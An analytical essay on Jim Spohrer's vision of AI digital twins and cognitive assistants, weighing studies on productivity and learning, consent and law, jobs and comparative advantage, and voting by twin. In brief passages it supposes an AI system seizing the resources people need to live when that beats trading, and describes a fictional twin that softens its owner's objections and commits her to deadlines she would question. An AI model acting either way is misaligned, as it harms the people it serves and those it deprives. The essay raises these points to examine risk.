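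They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of them in the first three months after launch hadn't. Either many of the new apps aren't very good, or people haven't found them yet. The data exclude software that firms write for internal use. They also exclude small programs that people make for their own jobs, and an assistant for everyone might produce a great many of those.

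Spohrer partly anticipated this problem. In *AI Digital Twins of People*, he calls communication the bottleneck in solving society's complex problems, and code review is a form of communication. Demirer similarly advises managers to put people and AI where work is piling up, as Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. If assistants only helped people produce more drafts, everyone would also have more to read.

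### The framework paper

In *People's Interactions with Cognitive Assistants for Enhanced Performances*, Siddike, Spohrer and colleagues (2018) propose that interacting with an assistant improves a person's cognition and intelligence, and that this makes them more capable and so improves their performance.

The evidence is 15 responses to an online questionnaire from March 2017, mostly about assistants such as Siri. Respondents gave their opinions on whether assistants improved each of these things, and most said their performance had improved. One said Siri helped them get to places faster. Nobody measured the respondents' performance with or without an assistant, so the paper can't show that performance improved or that it improved for the proposed reason.

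Most respondents preferred not to use assistants, because they thought assistants made them lazy. One respondent who agreed that assistants raised their intelligence wrote that using them "makes me seem smarter than I am". Siddike and colleagues count this in favour of the framework, but someone would also seem smarter if the assistant were doing the thinking for them.

### Learning with the assistant and without it

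Spohrer says an assistant mustn't create "debilitating dependency", which is a stricter standard than the questionnaire. The 2014 draft makes one exception, for people at the end of life, whose assistants must do more and more for them. He also likes Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a "bicycle for the mind". A bicycle makes its rider much faster, but the rider still has to pedal and can walk afterwards.

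A good way to test whether people depend on an assistant is to take it away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed as a tutor, and the rest with only their usual materials. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the tutor used input from teachers and gave hints instead of direct answers.

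Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% lower on an exam where nobody had AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most of them asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would raise the practice scores further but wouldn't help students who copy the answers learn any more.

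Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did about as well on the exam. The safeguards prevented the harm but didn't produce the extra learning that Hamm promises from an "expert tutor." Anyone looking only at the practice scores would have expected a large gain in learning.

Other trials have found gains. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class. Half the students used the tutor for the first topic, and the other half used it for the second. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. Instructors had written worked solutions into the tutor's instructions and told it to go one step at a time. The students were tested right after the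 lessons, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered months later.

A simpler tutor can also help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference in learning between the two groups with hints wasn't significant. The hints were written, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT matches a human tutor in conversation.

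Research from 2026 also suggests that the assistant's design matters a lot. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged students that was forbidden to give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. It concludes that such a system can help students manage their own learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable ChatGPT-4. Both models are now old, and such an analysis can easily miss small differences, but it provides no evidence that a stronger model automatically teaches better.

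The upskilling Spohrer envisions is mainly for working adults, who have less protection than students against using AI without learning, because their employers want the task finished. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it do the work.

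Learning less may not matter for tasks where the assistant is reliable and always available, just as few people mind that they can't do long division. It matters more when people have to catch the assistant's mistakes, as code reviewers do, because that takes the knowledge they may have skipped learning.

Spohrer's promises of an obedient assistant and an expert tutor also conflict. The Turkish students' tutor withheld answers because the researchers and teachers had set it up that way. A personal assistant takes its instructions from its owner, who can tell it to stop giving hints and just write the report if it's due the next morning.

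## Who would control the twins, and who would gain or lose?

Spohrer's essay asks readers whether they want an AI twin of themselves, though he says most of them already have several, built by online retailers and social media companies. In *Reflecting on generative AI*, a service-science.info blog post containing his answers from late 2023, he adds LinkedIn, which predicts what job might suit a person. Because the companies build these twins for their own purposes, Spohrer thinks people should build some for their own use, preferably with open-source tools.

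Of the four answers in *AI Digital Twins of People*, "yes" is the only one that a person can put into effect alone. Spohrer thinks Weizenbaum would say "never" because he doubted that people could tell real from fake well enough to cope with powerful AI. Weizenbaum could have refused to build his own twin, but he couldn't have stopped a shop from modelling him. The example for "not without my permission" is Olga Loiek, who made a video about finding that someone had cloned her in China without asking her. Spohrer tells the undecided that technology amplifies good and bad actors alike, which doesn't help them decide.

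### Owning one twin among many

A person who builds their own twin doesn't replace the twins that others have of them. If Spohrer finished his tomorrow, Amazon would still know what he had bought, and its predictions about him would be as good as before. Nativi, Craglia and Sciullo (2022) observe in *MyDigitalTwin*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, that personal twins are generally made by the organisations that control the necessary data. Their project also explored how governments might use such twins with citizens.

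Ownership does help a little. Spohrer says people must become "aware" actors before they can be responsible ones, and a twin built from someone's purchases could show them what a retailer can infer. A twin that runs on its owner's computer gives a platform no new data, but a rented one may give it the owner's diary and email as well.

An employer's control over a twin is harder to escape. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional designer, Maya, whose twin is made from her emails, documents, calendar and meeting transcripts. Much of that material would normally be on her employer's servers, so even if Maya took her twin to a new job, the old firm could build another from the same files.

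Factory workers have already met a mild version of this problem. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues spent two years trying out assistants that collect and share operators' knowledge, as they report in *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024). The 40 operators and managers saw that production problems could be solved faster, but the assistants also raised worries about surveillance and tensions between the two groups. Kernan Freire and colleagues mention that employees sometimes hide what they know to keep the power it gives them. This is sensible, because the factory needs a machinist less once the system has the machinist's tricks.

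Bonagiri and colleagues call ownership "the wrong frame". They would rather give people the right to know when anyone holds a model of them, to see and dispute its claims about them, to limit its uses and to have it retired. They also want separate consent for each step. Diego, the patient in their other fictional case, might let his clinic use his records without agreeing to let it simulate how he would react if his therapist involved his family. He might also agree to the simulation but refuse to let an insurer see the results.

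They use the term "shadow twin" for a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent. Spohrer's own twin could contain many shadow twins, because it would hold a small model of everyone he knows, and his essay doesn't mention asking them. Weizenbaum could have refused to have a twin and still been modeled in his former student's twin. A right to inspect such models would be difficult to enforce, because a regulator can audit an insurer but can hardly audit everyone's private twin.

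### What the law covers

American lawmakers have focused on faces and voices. McDermott (2026) reports in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that a Senate committee unanimously advanced a bill on 18 June to create a federal right to one's voice and likeness. The full Senate and the House would still have to pass it. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed hadn't licensed. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that a platform could be liable for up to $750,000 per work.

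The bill protects "voice and visual likeness", according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). That covers what Spohrer calls a clone. It wouldn't cover a retailer's model of a shopper or a small twin that only predicts what a colleague will say, because neither has a face or voice. Someone in Loiek's position could use the law against copies on American platforms, but it would do little for Diego if an insurer simulated him.

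Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) objects in *Tell Congress* that the bill misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas and adds another layer of internet censorship. She has a point about privacy, at least where the replica models someone's behaviour. The risk of censorship depends on how platforms respond, but the possible penalties give them a good reason to remove doubtful content.

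European law gives people more control over their data through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets them see, correct and delete personal data and object to its use. However, Bonagiri and colleagues point out that consenting to data processing doesn't mean consenting to a simulation of one's mind. Correcting an address is also much easier than correcting an inference spread across a model's internal numbers.

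The GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions apply when a machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. If Diego's therapist reads the simulation and then decides, a human has made the decision. Diego may be harmed even earlier, when the therapist starts to treat his disagreement as a symptom that the model predicted. Diego and Maya are fictional, so their cases show gaps in the rules but not how many people those gaps affect.

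### Disclosure and hijacking

After the 2023 lecture, someone asked Spohrer whether they had been listening to him or to his twin. "Exactly!" he replied. He said that someday people would know only because he wanted his twin to identify itself. In his own work, he records and discloses which AI tool he used, who made it and when. He suggests three rules for companies: never upload confidential data, never trust unverified results, and always say when AI helped. He accepts that the record-keeping lowers productivity somewhat.

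A label works only while an honest person controls the twin. Spohrer fears that a company or a criminal could hijack his, and a hijacker would turn the label off. He thinks hidden watermarks are too easily defeated to help. The hijacker could impersonate him and could also use the twin to work out what would persuade him, so a more accurate twin is more worth stealing. Keeping confidential material out of the twin would limit the damage, but would also leave it with little information about his work.

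Disclosure also doesn't establish that the owner agrees with what the twin says. Maya's twin promises deadlines that she would have questioned, and it softens her objections. A client who knows that a twin wrote the message still doesn't know whether the deadline is real. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest letting such a twin draft messages but not send them, which is safer but saves less time.

Spohrer adds that he might want access to someone's twin before answering some of their questions. Among friends this is a fair exchange. If employers or universities adopted the same policy, people who didn't want a twin would find it hard to say no.

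### Tasks, jobs and leavers

In the INFORMS article, Spohrer and Demirkan write that AI automates tasks, not jobs, and that cutting large numbers of jobs shouldn't be a firm's main goal. People would keep the work that needs judgement, trust or empathy. In his 2023 article, Spohrer adds that AI won't replace service providers, but that trusted providers who use it well will replace those who don't.

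People can lose their jobs even if all of this is true. If AI takes over half the tasks of each person in a team of ten, it hasn't automated any whole job, but five people can do the work that is left. The other five keep their jobs only if customers want about twice as much of the work. A translator can also lose her clients to a colleague with better software.

Spohrer told a lecture audience that GDP per worker could rise through more output or fewer employees, and that he expected both, "in waves". He thinks large firms may shrink and that the people who leave will join more entrepreneurial ventures, where they will learn faster. He expects paid, purposeful work to continue, although the activities and forms of payment will change.

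Spohrer's INFORMS article predicts that firms will use more contractors and crowd platforms. But when a student asked which field AI would disrupt most, Spohrer passed on the view that gig workers who produce art, video, music and marketing copy would feel the biggest short-term effect. People leaving large firms could therefore end up in the kind of work that AI affects first. The new ventures may not hire many of them either, since the article also reports that digital workers are faster, more accurate and cheaper than employees for a growing number of tasks.

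The software evidence from 2026 gives him some support. Demirer and colleagues found that AI multiplied code much more than finished releases, because human effort remained the bottleneck. When one input becomes abundant and people still need the other, the scarce one usually gains value. This lasts only while AI can't do the scarce part. AI was already taking over much of the code review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

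### The law of comparative advantage

In an appendix to his 2014 draft, Spohrer lists three non-technical worries about cognitive assistants: threats to privacy and security, to jobs, and to the survival of the species. He answers all three in one sentence, saying that by the law of comparative advantage everyone gains most when all entities "up their game". The draft was unfinished, with question marks still in the text, but this argument is a common reply to fears about automation.

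Under the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a digital worker and a person can each spend a day drafting contracts or handling client calls.

| | Contracts in a day | Calls in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital worker | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

If the person and the digital worker each spend half the day on each task, together they produce 50.5 contracts and handle 52.5 calls. If the person handles calls all day instead, the digital worker needs to handle only 47.5 calls to reach the same total. That leaves it time for 52.5 contracts, so together they produce two more contracts in the same working time. The person has the comparative advantage in calls because they give up only a fifth of a contract for each call, while the digital worker gives up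 a whole one.

The law doesn't determine how much the person will earn. The digital worker could handle those five calls in a twentieth of a day, so an employer who can hire as many digital workers as it likes won't pay the person more than a twentieth of a digital worker's daily price. If that price is $200, the person can earn at most $10. If it falls 13-fold, as the cost of achieving a given AI test score has each year, the most the person can earn is 77 cents. The person is still better off trading than not trading, but can't live on that income.

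Falling prices would partly make up for lower pay. A person paid 77 cents could still buy as many calls as before, and other things that digital workers make cheaply. But falling prices would help less with food, housing and energy, which depend on land and power that AI can't copy and may itself need.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher on the economics of AI, argued in 2025 that wages could fall below subsistence. AI workers would multiply much faster than the land, power and equipment that all workers need, so each extra worker would add less to output than the last. The usual precedent is horses, which presumably kept a comparative advantage in some work after the tractor arrived, but that work was worth less than their feed.

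Economists who expect wages to hold up can answer that computing capacity is also scarce. If there is always more valuable work for AI to do, the daily price of using it stays high, and so does the most an employer would pay a person for the same work. People may also still want humans for some jobs, such as nursing or teaching, even when a machine could do them. Unlike horses, people can also vote and own things, so someone with shares in data centres could live well on the income from them even if their wage fell to almost nothing.

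Spohrer's plan for everyone to have 100 digital workers looks like an answer of this last kind, but it may be a weak one. If anyone can copy a digital worker, competition will push its earnings down towards its running costs, so even 100 of them won't bring in much. The owners of chips, power stations and land would do better.

The law of comparative advantage is even less informative about survival, because it compares trading with not trading and leaves out theft. In the example, trade produces two extra contracts a day. If the resources that keep the person alive could produce three, a system able to seize them would gain more by seizing them than by trading. Elsewhere, Spohrer has argued that trust rests on rights and responsibilities backed by penalties. This is a better answer, because penalties can make theft unprofitable.

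### Why his general AI has to be accountable

This explains his unusual definition of general AI. In the answers on service-science.info, Spohrer calls high IQ scores a "low bar". His own standard includes having an identity built on episodic memory and taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions. He compares the arrival of general AI to the invention of the limited liability company, which needed a legal foundation as well as a clever idea. He therefore expects it between 2035 and 2040 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2060 to 2080.

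Spohrer's definition of general AI follows from service science, where legal responsibility separates an actor from a resource. It's less useful for predicting how AI will affect people. A system could take over most office work and still not count as general AI because no court could hold it responsible. A parliament could also grant legal status to a fairly unintelligent system.

Legal status for AIs might even make accountability worse. A court can fine a company because companies have assets. If an AI had none, the people it harmed could win their case and collect nothing, while its owner blamed the AI. Bonagiri and colleagues already see this danger with twins, because the provider, the deploying organisation and the user can each blame the others. They propose logs that record who permitted an action and whether a person or a twin carried it out, which would help long before 2035.

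### Voting by twin

In *AI Digital Twins of People*, Spohrer imagines new forms of government in which a collective intelligence votes "on a thousand issues a thousand times a day". Taken literally, that is a million votes a day for each citizen. Someone who spent an hour a day checking these votes, at ten seconds each, could check 360.

Almost everything would therefore depend on the twin's accuracy. If it matched its owner on three issues in four, as the Columbia twins did with survey answers, it would cast 250 wrong votes in every thousand. Random errors would largely cancel out across a big electorate, but errors from relying on demographics wouldn't. A farmer who disagreed with most farmers could find that her twin voted with them. If the twins predicted votes mainly from demographics, the government could run the whole election from census data, and few people would accept the result.

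Even a perfectly accurate twin would leave a problem with consent. Someone who would probably accept a marriage proposal isn't engaged until they have heard it and said yes. Voters can similarly change their minds up to the last moment, often because somebody has argued with them. Bonagiri and colleagues would allow simulated publics to supplement real participation but not replace it. Hijacking could also happen on a larger scale, since a company that supplied the model behind millions of twins could swing votes with one update.

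In his lecture answers, Spohrer describes a more modest version, in which twins quickly share their owners' opinions so that people are better informed and policies improve. This would be a kind of opinion poll, which can be useful even if it is somewhat wrong.

### Who could afford one

A simple clone is already cheap, but keeping a good twin up to date takes time and a well-documented life, which retired executives are more likely to have than night-shift cleaners. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest public provision or insurance cover for twins where they become necessary, for instance as memory aids. They also want limits on how many powerful proxies an institution can deploy. Without such limits, a landlord could use thousands of twins to negotiate over every flat in the city at once, putting a tenant with a single twin at a disadvantage.

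Energy could be another limit. Spohrer warns that digital twins use a lot of it, and his figures imply that a machine matching a human brain would need about 20 megawatts. Eight billion of those would draw roughly 8,000 times as much power as humanity now uses. Nobody is proposing that, and today's twins need far less, partly because they are idle most of the time. A twin that stayed synchronized with its owner all day while rehearsing a trillion conversations would lose much of that saving.

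When a student asked whether the concentration of power in a few AI companies could be a problem, Spohrer said yes and suggested searching for "regulatory capture" to find "more scary stuff". His main practical response is open-source tools, which would let people run twins without a platform's permission. Most people would still depend on a few companies for chips, and probably for models.

Another student asked whether progress could be controlled. Spohrer said it could not, but that people are resilient and can recover from disasters. He recommended *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about rebuilding civilisation after a collapse, and advised thinking about disasters a bit without dwelling on them. He had considered avoiding AI himself, but decided that responsible people should understand it because bad actors would use it anyway.

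Resilience is less help to someone whose twin has been stolen than it is against a power cut or a failed harvest. Even after the victim changes their passwords, the thief will still know how they think.
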